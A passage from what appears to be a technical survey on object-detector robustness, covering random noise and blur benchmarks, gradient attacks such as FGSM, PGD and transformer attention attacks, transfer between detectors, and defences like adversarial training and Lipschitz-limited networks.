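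| Condition | FLIR-C, severity 2 | LLVIP-C, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.6 | 93.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 28.1 | 67.5 |
| Impulse noise | 13.2 | 71.3 |
| Defocus blur | 52.5 | 80.5 |
| Motion blur | 51.7 | 78.3 |
| Fog | 73.6 | 50.9 |
| Brightness | 75.2 | 35.4 |
| Contrast | 75.5 | 0.0 |

If Medeiros and colleagues used the standard ImageNet-C settings, the two noises at severity 2 have nearly the same PSNR on a mid-grey picture. But the detector scored less than half as high under impulse noise as under Gaussian noise. Part of that gap could come from dark areas in the infrared pictures, where impulse noise has a lower PSNR.

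On LLVIP, the detector scored four points higher under impulse noise than under Gaussian noise. That gap is smaller than the spread Medeiros and colleagues report for either score, and Gaussian noise is stronger than impulse noise at severity 5.

Noise harmed detection much more on FLIR at severity 2 than on LLVIP at severity 5. Medeiros and colleagues attribute this to FLIR's low image quality. FLIR's images also have a lower resolution than LLVIP's (640 by 512 pixels against 1280 by 1024), so distant cars and people probably cover fewer pixels.

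The LLVIP column also shows that noise does not always do more harm than changes in light. Changes in brightness and contrast lowered the score far more than noise did, and at severity 5 the contrast change reduced the score to zero. Medeiros and colleagues point out that infrared images have little contrast to begin with.

#### Noise and blur against brightness and occlusion

Tests on ordinary colour photographs more often find noise among the most harmful conditions. In *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025), which uses underwater pictures, noise lowered YOLOv12m's score from 0.770 to 0.192, while blur lowered it to 0.557 and low contrast to 0.712. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that noise and strong blur were hardest on COCO and that changes in brightness were among the easiest. Noise did less harm on the same study's own dataset, possibly because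 the program shrank those pictures after adding the noise. If a picture is shrunk to half its width and height by averaging pixels, the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise is also halved, so testers should report whether they added noise before or after resizing.

In *Performance Evaluation of Visual Object Detection Models of Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Lu (2025) applied seven changes to KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. The strength of each change was random within the range shown. Lu tested YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 model, and counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.8.

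| Change | Range | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 0.763 | 0.400 | 0.524 |
| Brightness | × 0.3 to 2.0 | 0.761 | 0.383 | 0.509 |
| Random occlusion | 5% to 30% of the image | 0.671 | 0.358 | 0.466 |
| Gaussian blur | 3 to 15 pixels | 0.745 | 0.273 | 0.399 |
| Fog | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.174 | 0.285 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 2% to 7% | 0.704 | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| Motion blur | 15 to 30 pixels | 0.701 | 0.112 | 0.192 |
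| Gaussian noise | σ from 5 to 20 | 0.713 | 0.035 | 0.067 |

Lu concludes that Gaussian noise and motion blur do the most harm, and brightness and occlusion the least. Like any such ranking, this one depends on the ranges chosen.

The detector performed surprisingly badly under Gaussian noise. It lost more than 90% of its recall, even though the strongest setting, σ = 20, is slightly milder than severity 1 in ImageNet-C. The salt-and-pepper noise was generally stronger by PSNR, yet F1 was four times higher under it. The strict IoU limit cannot explain this difference, since it applied to every row. One possible cause is that pixel values were not clipped, as Lu's formula has no clipping step. Out-of-range values could then have wrapped around, filling bright skies and dark shadows with extreme pixels. Another test should confirm the Gaussian result before anyone relies on it.

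Judging by the table, noise seems to make the detector miss objects, although Lu suggests that it makes the detector mistake background for objects. For every 100 real objects, the detector drew about 12 false boxes on clean images and between one and two under Gaussian noise. It also drew far fewer boxes overall under noise.

In Lu's per-class results, noise again harmed detection of small objects more. Salt-and-pepper noise lowered F1 by 45% for cars and 69% for pedestrians, while Gaussian noise lowered it by 86% and 93%, respectively. Pedestrians are also narrow, which makes the IoU threshold harder to meet.

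### Filters, denoisers and training on noise

The simplest remedy is to filter the image before detection. An averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 block around it, and a median filter replaces it with the median of that block. The table shows the root mean square error that remains in the grey test image after filtering.

| Filter | 5% salt-and-pepper | Gaussian, σ = 28.5 |
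|---|---|---|
| none | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| median | 0.2 | 11.6 |

The median filter removes almost all salt-and-pepper noise, because a block comes out wrong only if at least five of its nine pixels are white or at least five are black. Even at ImageNet-C's highest setting of 27%, this affects less than 1% of values on a plain background. Against Gaussian noise, the median filter does slightly worse than averaging, since every pixel in the block is a little wrong and none is an obvious outlier.

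Averaging and median filters both damage clean pictures. Averaging blurs every edge, while the median keeps straight edges sharp but erases anything that fills less than half the block, such as a line one pixel wide or a distant drone that covers 2 by 2 pixels. A common refinement applies the median only to pixels that are exactly black or white, which leaves most of a clean picture unchanged.

Gaussian noise needs a denoiser that averages more selectively, such as non-local means, which averages similar patches even if they are far apart in the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich put it in front of a ResNet-50 classifier and set its strength for each image from an estimate of the noise. This should have left clean images almost unchanged, but the classifier's mean corruption error over all 15 corruptions rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the denoiser slightly blurred images that had no noise,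 which cancelled out the gains on noisy ones. Denoising may still help when a camera's noise is steady and known, but it is risky as a general safeguard.

Training on noisy images is meant to make a network handle noise without altering the input first. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports that training classifiers on Gaussian and speckle noise also helped with corruptions that were not in the training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich had less success with stability training, a related method that trains a network to give the same output with and without noise. It raised the mean corruption error at every setting they tried and did not help even with other kinds of noise.

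The strength of the training noise may explain the difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich's strongest noise was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.058, which is below that of the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* stresses that the noise needs proper tuning. Too much noise also harms training, since Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on noisy images left a network underfitted, meaning it learned its task less well. Training on Gaussian noise goes against the ImageNet-C advice not to train on the test corruptions.

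Medeiros and colleagues improved their infrared detector without adding noise to the training images. Fine-tuning on clean infrared pictures had raised its clean FLIR score from 65.5 to 77.6 but lowered its score under impulse noise from 17.7 to 13.2. They therefore averaged each weight of the fine-tuned network with the matching weight of the original COCO network:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_COCO + λ θ_infrared, with λ = 0.5

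On FLIR, the averaged network scored 42.5 under Gaussian noise, up from 28.1, and 22.5 under impulse noise. On LLVIP, it scored 86.7 and 88.5, gains of 19 and 17 points. It also improved on clean images, by 4.6 points on FLIR and 2.4 on LLVIP. It runs as fast as a single detector, but the method needs two networks of the same design, one trained on broader data. Even with averaging, the detector lost almost three quarters of its clean FLIR score under impulse noise at severity 2.

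## The fast gradient sign method and other gradient attacks on detectors

An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate which changes to an image will most reduce the network's accuracy. These changes can be much smaller than random noise that reduces accuracy by the same amount. Researchers first studied them in image classifiers.

### Adversarial examples in classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. Starting from a correctly labelled image x, they looked for the change r that minimised:

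c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the network towards the wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. The search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

Some of these images also fooled networks that had not been used to find them, an effect now called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues computed images of handwritten digits that fooled one small network every time. A similar network with half as many units per hidden layer misclassified 20% of them. Of the images computed to fool the second network, only 7% fooled the first.

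The search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the network's loss on image x with correct label y. Its gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, so it moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. It needs only one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

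Goodfellow and colleagues explain the method's success with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the small effects add up:

change in score = ε × average size of a weight × number of inputs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attack changes each value by ε = 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction that lowers the score. The score then falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. In a logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, that drop lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 5%. If each value changed by the same amount in a random direction, the effects on the score would mostly cancel out.

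For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst change possible within the limit ε on how much each pixel can change. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. An ε of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. A deeper network misread 89.4% of the digits that FGSM had altered.

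Researchers disagree about whether real networks are linear enough for this explanation. These networks consist of many pieces, each exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. FGSM could still work if neighbouring pieces slope in similar directions, but the gradient at the original image becomes less reliable as the step gets longer.

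### Many small steps

Suppose the budget lets a pixel rise by eight levels, but the loss increases over the first three and then falls. FGSM jumps straight to eight and may end with a lower loss than it started with. An attack that moves one level at a time and recalculates the gradient after each step will stay close to three.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this version as the basic iterative method, also known as I-FGSM:

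xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clipping step keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one level (α = 1) and took ten steps when ε was 8.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same steps but usually starts from a random point within the budget. A different start may reveal that lowering the pixel would have done more harm than raising it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses were very similar, so they conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better. This is good evidence for the networks they tested, but it does not rule out a rare, much worse change.

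They also trained a classifier on PGD examples to sort small photographs into ten classes, then attacked it in several ways. Each attack below may change a pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

A tester who ran only FGSM would overestimate this classifier's accuracy under attack by at least ten points. The error can be much larger for a network trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues found that, with large perturbation budgets, such networks learned to resist FGSM but had no resistance to PGD.

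They also point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any ε above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label, but FGSM failed to find that change. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes that FGSM underestimates the worst case, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard attack for testing defences.

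Taking more steps does not always make an attack more effective in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues printed their images, photographed the prints with a phone and ran a classifier on the photographs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at ε = 16, on about 100 randomly chosen pictures for each attack. The last attack in the table steps towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

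| Attack | Original file | Photograph of the print |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36% | 36% |
| Basic iterative | 28% | 49% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 1% | 60% |

The attack that was most effective when the network read the image file directly was the least effective after the image was printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the iterative attacks' successes. An attacker who can alter the file just before the network reads it avoids this problem.

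### The losses of a detector

Winter and colleagues give typical formulas for a detector's class, box and objectness losses:

L_class = −Σ log p(correct class)

L_box = Σ s(b − b̂), where s(z) = 0.5z² if |z| < 1, and |z| − 0.5 otherwise

L_object = −Σ [o log ô + (1 − o) log(1 − ô)]

The first two sums cover the candidate boxes matched to real objects during training. In the second, b is one of the four numbers that define the annotator's box, and b̂ is the detector's estimate of it. The third sum covers all candidates. In it, o is 1 if the candidate contains an object and 0 if not, and ô is the detector's objectness score. If the score for a real pedestrian falls from 0.9 to 0.1, that pedestrian's term in the third sum rises from 0.11 to 2.30.

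Raising the sum of a detector's losses produces an unpredictable mix of errors. An attacker who wants a particular error instead raises or lowers the matching loss term.

| Desired error | What the attack does |
|---|---|
| missed object | lowers the objectness or class scores of the candidates on the object |
| false object | raises the objectness of candidates on background |
| wrong label | lowers the score of the correct class and raises that of another |
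| misplaced box | raises the box loss |

For a wrong label of the attacker's choice, the quantity to maximise is the loss for the correct label minus the loss for the chosen one:

L(x + δ, y) − L(x + δ, y_target)

Other attacks exploit the filter that removes duplicate boxes. Daedalus shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so the filter keeps them all and the output fills with false objects. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed boxes, so the filter keeps them and discards the good ones.

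In 2017, Cihang Xie and colleagues published Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first gradient attacks on detectors. It uses only a classification loss. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang explained why such an attack can harm the whole detector. The class and box outputs share most of the network, so a change computed to disrupt one also disrupts the other. The duplicate filter then uses both outputs to decide which boxes to keep.

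Zhang and Wang tested SSD, a one-stage detector from 2016, on Pascal VOC photographs. Its mAP50 was 72.1 on clean images. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 levels, mAP50 fell to 1.5 under PGD on the class loss, 0.0 under PGD on the box loss and 0.3 under DAG. Even a limit of 2 levels lowered it to about 4. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a PSNR of 30 dB, a much smaller change than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which gives about 22 dB.

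### Seven detectors and four transferred attacks

All these tests used white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the detector. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target. The attacker usually computes the change on another detector, called a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers to the target.

Published results on transfer are hard to compare because each attack was tested on different images and detectors, with a different measure of success. Winter and colleagues therefore ran four attacks under the same conditions, using VOC photographs and seven detectors trained on COCO. The European Defence Fund partly funded the work, but the photographs are everyday pictures, so the results do not show how well the attacks work on military imagery.

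#### Two attacks that did not make the list

Winter and colleagues first tried TOG, an influential early set of attacks that can make objects vanish, add false ones or change labels. The untargeted version cut mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 on the YOLOv3 model supplied with TOG's code. They then tested the same attacked images on another implementation of YOLOv3, from the MMDetection software library, and its mAP fell only from 75.84 to 59.47. The vanishing version reduced the first model's mAP to 17.22 and the second's to 66.87. An attack computed on one model's weights may therefore do little harm to another model with the same design.

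AFOG, a newer attack made for transformer detectors, resizes each picture before computing how to alter it. DETR's mAP fell from 80.3 to 13.23 on the attacked pictures at the new size, but only to 66.56 after they were returned to their original dimensions. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which probably cancels much of the attack's finely tuned pattern.

Winter and colleagues left both attacks out of the main comparison because the attacks transferred poorly. However, accidental resizing is not a dependable defence, because an attacker who expects it can include it in the calculation. Zhang and Wang did this when they computed attacks on a YOLO model whose input size differed from their own detector's.

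#### Results for the other four

The main comparison covers these attacks:

- CAA changes labels in ways that fit the other objects in the scene. It uses YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together as surrogates.
- EBAD also changes labels. It adjusts the weight of each surrogate by repeatedly checking the loss of one "victim" detector.
- OSFD distorts the internal features on which a detector relies most, without aiming for any particular error.
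- PhantomSponges adds false objects by applying the same pattern to every picture.

The table shows what share of its clean mAP each detector lost. The name in brackets is the surrogate model for OSFD and the victim model for EBAD.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom-Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92% | 75% | 91% | 70% | 67% | 16% |
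| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 96% | 73% | 91% | 96% | 90% | 17% |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41% | 39% | 93% | 97% | 89% | 19% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 55% | 54% | 90% | 93% | 90% | 18% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 16% | 17% | 86% | 78% | 99% | 11% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 11% | 12% | 84% | 70% | 76% | 19% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 4% | 5% | 27% | 15% | 40% | 2% |

OSFD transferred best by a wide margin. CAA was highly effective against its two surrogate detectors but much weaker against newer ones. PhantomSponges did the least harm, partly because it tries to preserve correct detections and partly because a single pattern has to work on every image.

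DINO resisted every attack better than the other detectors. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks do not transfer to modern transformer detectors, but their table supports a narrower claim. DETR is also a transformer detector, and it lost about 90% of its score to OSFD. The Mask R-CNN model, which has a transformer backbone, lost 86% to images computed on YOLOv3, which does not have one. The convolutional YOLOX did almost as well as DINO against CAA and EBAD.

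The surrogates' backbones may explain part of the pattern. DINO lost the most to OSFD images computed on Mask R-CNN, the only surrogate that shares DINO's Swin family of backbones. These images lowered DINO's mAP by 40%, to about 54. As with the camouflage pattern computed against YOLOv3, none of these attacks used DINO's own gradients, so its scores do not prove it is immune.

Computing the change to each picture took an average of 17 seconds for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA on one graphics card. An attacker could prepare still images this way but could not keep up with live video. PhantomSponges needs no new calculation for each picture, so it is easier to use, though its effect is weaker.

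#### Finding objects and naming them

Winter and colleagues add two scores to mAP. The first, AP_loc, treats all classes as one, so it ignores wrong labels. The second is the classification success ratio:

CSR = objects found and correctly labelled / all real objects

The CSR does not fully separate labelling from localisation, though it is meant to. Given ten objects, a detector that finds them all but mislabels five has a CSR of 0.5, and so does one that misses five and labels the rest correctly. Only AP_loc distinguishes these cases, so readers need both scores.

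AP_loc and CSR together show that the two attacks damaged YOLOv3 in different ways. EBAD lowered AP_loc by 20% and CSR by 51%, so most of the harm was in the labels. OSFD reduced AP_loc to only 5.2 but left CSR at 25.6%. The detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, so many false boxes must have ranked above the correct ones.

These separate scores are less reliable for FCOS and Mask R-CNN. Their published rows are identical, even on clean images, almost certainly because of a copying error.

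### Measuring the size of an attack

Comparing attacks fairly also requires knowing how visible their changes to the image are. Most researchers report the largest change to any pixel value, the L∞ norm, and label the limit ε. Winter and colleagues found that the meaning of ε varies between attacks. EBAD uses it to limit the total change, while CAA uses it to limit only each step, so the total can be larger. OSFD with ε = 5 changed some pixel values by 7.

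Even a correctly measured L∞ norm is a poor guide to what people see, because it reflects only the most altered value. The L2 norm takes the whole picture into account:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

A third measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), compares the features that a trained network extracts from both versions of a picture, and a score of zero means no difference. Earlier research found that LPIPS agrees with human judgement better than traditional measures do.

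OSFD had the smallest L∞ norm in the benchmark and an LPIPS of 0.19. EBAD with ε = 10 allowed larger changes to individual pixel values but had a lower LPIPS of 0.11. At ε = 50, EBAD had an LPIPS of 0.62 and visibly distorted the images. The L2 norm followed LPIPS more closely than L∞ did. Winter and colleagues could hardly see changes with an LPIPS below 0.2 and noticed clear flaws above 0.3, but they ran no study with human viewers.

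The OSFD comparison is slightly unfair because it measures the L∞ norm at the image size the attack uses, but LPIPS after resizing the pictures to their original dimensions. Resizing alone can soften a picture, so some of the 0.19 LPIPS may not come from the attack.

LPIPS also varied widely between photographs. For CAA with ε = 30, it averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting can produce a perturbation that is nearly invisible in one photograph and obvious in another.

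### Attacking the attention of transformer detectors

Six months after the benchmark, *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) showed that resistance to transferred images, which DINO had, does not guarantee resistance to a white-box attack. The paper's attack targets the attention step of transformer detectors. For each location in an image, attention computes weights that determine how much the network draws on other locations. In a picture of a dog, the location of the head might draw mostly on the body and legs.

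The attack first runs the detector on the clean picture and records which locations fall inside confident boxes. It then sets a false target for the weights at those locations, such as equal weight for every part of the picture. PGD changes the pixels until the real weights are close to that target, without using the detector's class or box loss.

The table gives each detector's COCO mAP, averaged over ten IoU thresholds, under a ten-step attack that can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The attack was run with four false targets, and the table shows the result for the most effective one against each detector.

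| Detector | Clean | AFOG | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 1.44 |

The DINO design that kept at least 60% of its score in every transfer test lost 97% of it here. The two tests use different images, and the weights may differ too, but the gap is far too wide for these differences to matter much. Resistance to transferred attacks shows only that the attacker used the wrong surrogate, not that the detector is robust.

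Model size did not provide much protection either. DINO with the EVA backbone and more than a billion parameters fell from 62.1 to 11.6. Random noise with the same budget hardly affected the two detectors in the table.

The attack also transferred between DETR and a version of DINO with the same backbone, ResNet-50. Attack images computed on DETR lowered that version's score from 49.2 to 12.2, a loss of 75%. This supports the idea that a shared backbone helps an attack transfer and weakens the claim that DINO's design protects it.

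Jayasundara and colleagues infer that the weakness lies in attention itself, because all four false targets worked. But the altered pixels pass through the backbone first and may damage its features too, and no experiment separates the two effects. They also adopted AFOG's test settings without reporting results for resized attack images, so their attack may be as fragile to resizing as AFOG.

### Adversarial training

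The most common defence is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, and their digit classifier's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues describe the general aim as finding the network weights θ with the lowest loss under the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum taken over all δ within the budget

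Zhang and Wang adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for detectors. For each training picture, they compute one FGSM image from the class loss and another from the box loss, and train on whichever raises the total loss more. They avoid adding the two losses because the gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel. In their test, adding the losses gave worse results on both clean and attacked images.

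Their training raised SSD's mAP50 from 1.5 to 29.1 under attacks on the class loss and from 0.0 to 31.9 under attacks on the box loss. However, it lowered the score on clean images from 72.1 to 48.0, and the clean score on COCO from 39.8 to 27.8.

Winter and colleagues report a much smaller drop in mAP. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on attacked VOC images and measured its mAP on clean and attacked test images. The OSFD images in this experiment were generated using YOLOv3.

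| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| clean pictures | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD protected the detector fairly well against the other attacks, while training on EBAD left it weaker against OSFD. Winter and colleagues attribute this difference to the attacks' different aims, since EBAD changes labels and OSFD disrupts locations as well. Training on the mixture came close to the best result in every column and lowered the score on clean pictures by less than three points.

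Replacing three quarters of the CAA-attacked training images with clean ones raised the score on clean images by about two points but lowered the score under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

These defended scores probably overstate the protection. Winter and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the attacks against each retrained detector, and the second row suggests they did not. Fine-tuning on clean pictures, which is not a defence, raised the score under a milder version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. They attribute this to the detector's better fit to VOC pictures. A simpler explanation is that the attack images were computed for the old weights and worked less well against the new ones.

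If so, the table measures resistance to transferred attacks, whereas a fair test of a defence recomputes the attack on the trained model. The results can differ widely. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained was 86.0% accurate on attack images computed on an ordinary copy of the network, but only 45.8% accurate on those computed on the classifier itself. Zhang and Wang's detector scored about 49 under attacks computed on other detectors, no worse than on clean pictures, but about 30 under attacks on its own losses.

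### Detectors with limited sensitivity

Another defence limits how strongly the network can react to any small change, whatever attack produced it. A network g is L-Lipschitz if:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖δ‖₂

With L = 1, changing the input by a distance of 3 can move the output by at most 3. The limits of successive layers multiply, so a network made entirely of layers with L = 1 also has a limit of 1.

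In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD in this way, with a strict version called LipSSD and a looser one called SLipSSD. Neither version guarantees correct detections, because the part that predicts the boxes and the duplicate filter have no limit on their sensitivity. The researchers avoided transformer detectors because limiting the sensitivity of attention is still unsolved.

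The detectors were tested on VOC, on KITTI's driving scenes and on LARD, a set of simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft. The table gives mAP50 on clean images, under PGD on the class loss and under TOG's vanishing attack. The attacks had full access to each detector.

| Images and L2 budget | Detector | Clean | PGD | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 3 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
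| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 47.7 |

On VOC, the strict version lost 22 points on clean images and the looser one lost nearly 14. The loss was at most three points on KITTI and less than one on LARD. Lébé and colleagues suggest that VOC, with its 20 varied classes, is a harder problem. Their networks also cannot start from ordinary pre-trained weights, which may hurt accuracy more when there is more to learn.

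The KITTI results look better than the VOC ones partly because the attack is much weaker. The budgets are L2 norms, so the same budget changes each pixel value less in a larger image. Spread evenly, a budget of 3 changes each value in a 300 by 300 pixel VOC image by about 1.5 levels out of 255, while a budget of 1 changes each value in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel KITTI image by 0.14 levels.

An attacker can, however, concentrate the budget on one part of the picture. On a runway of 50 by 50 pixels, a budget of 1 is enough to change every value by nearly three levels. This may be why the ordinary SSD's performance collapsed on LARD, where most pictures contain a single small runway.

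Lébé and colleagues also combined the looser version with Zhang and Wang's training method and raised the VOC budget to 5. The combined detector scored 61.2 on clean images, against 64.1 for an ordinary SSD with the same training. It did slightly worse on the two attacks used in training (13.2 against 16.8 for the class loss, and 31.9 against 33.3 for the box loss), but better on all four attacks not used in training, by 15 points on TOG's mislabelling attack and by 2 to 5 on the others.

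The same experiment suggests that how much adversarial training lowers the score on clean images depends heavily on details of the method. With its original settings, Zhang and Wang's training gave a clean score of 46.6. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, and changing the optimiser raised the clean score to 64.1 and improved resistance to every attack. The clean score was still almost 15 points below that of the undefended SSD.

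## How random noise and adversarial noise are related

Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) all change pixel values, and lists of test conditions often group them together as types of noise. Generating Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise requires no information about the detector, so one set of noisy images can test every model. The tester has to run FGSM again for each model because it uses that model's gradient.

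### Average case and worst case

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define noise tests and attack tests in terms of the error set, the set of all images that a classifier gets wrong. A noise test estimates how often a noisy copy of an image falls in that set. An attack test searches for the image in the set that is nearest to the original and checks whether it is within the allowed distance.

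If one in a million noisy copies of an image makes a model fail, a tester who tries 1,000 random copies has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. An attack that follows the gradient may find a failure in a single step.

The fairest control for FGSM changes every pixel value by the same ε but chooses at random whether to raise or lower it. In the linear model with 150,528 inputs, FGSM lowered the score by 5.9 by changing each value by one brightness level. Random changes of the same size typically move the score by only 0.015, because most of the small effects cancel. To match FGSM, each random change would have to be about 388 levels, but an image has only 256.

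### Why random noise has to be so much larger

The number 388 is the square root of 150,528, and it also appears in a more general argument. Treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The images that get one label are separated from the rest by a boundary, and an ideal attack takes the shortest path to it, of length r. A random direction makes some angle θ with that path and meets a flat boundary after a distance of r / cos θ. In a space of d dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, and cos θ is typically about 1/√d. Therefore:

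length needed in a random direction ≈ √d × r

The factor is only typical. By the same geometry, about one random direction in forty reaches the boundary at half that length.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already separated the two kinds of robustness in theory. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the square-root rule also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. It also covered cases between random and adversarial noise, where an attacker can choose the worst change only within a random set of m out of d directions. The attacker then needs a change √(d/m) times as long as the ideal attack. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long, so a change can be almost entirely random and still be dangerous.

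They checked this prediction on four image classifiers with 1,000 images each, and the average length was within 10% of the prediction for m between 1% and 100% of d. This check did not include purely random noise, where m is 1. The limit on curvature also becomes stricter as m shrinks, and their estimates from slices of real boundaries met it when m was about 0.1% of d. The evidence is therefore weaker for the full factor of 388 than for the intermediate cases.

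#### Sparse and correlated noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other kinds of noise, again for boundaries that are nearly flat close to the image. One is a sparse noise meant to represent salt-and-pepper noise, which it matches only loosely. In high dimensions their formula changes nearly every pixel, mostly by a little, while 5% salt-and-pepper noise leaves 95% of pixels unchanged. The basic argument still applies to real salt-and-pepper noise, since independent errors at scattered pixels also tend to cancel. They don't cancel completely, because 5% salt-and-pepper noise, averaged over many draws, moves every pixel 5% of the way towards mid-grey, which slightly lowers the contrast.

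Their result for correlated Gaussian noise matters more for cameras, whose processing spreads one pixel's error to its neighbours. If w is the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive and Σ describes how the errors vary together, scaled to a total variance of 1, the factor of √d becomes approximately:

‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖

With independent noise, this factor equals √d, or 388 for the example image. If all the noise is spread evenly over 1% of the directions, and the classifier relies only on those directions, the factor drops to 39. Noise of the same overall strength can therefore do far more harm when its pattern resembles the features a model uses.

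### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues worked out how close the nearest error must be, given how often a classifier fails in Gaussian noise. They start with a flat boundary, so that the error set is everything on its far side, called a half-space. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normal random number with the same standard deviation σ as the noise in each pixel value, however many pixels there are. If μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, then:

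distance to the boundary = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

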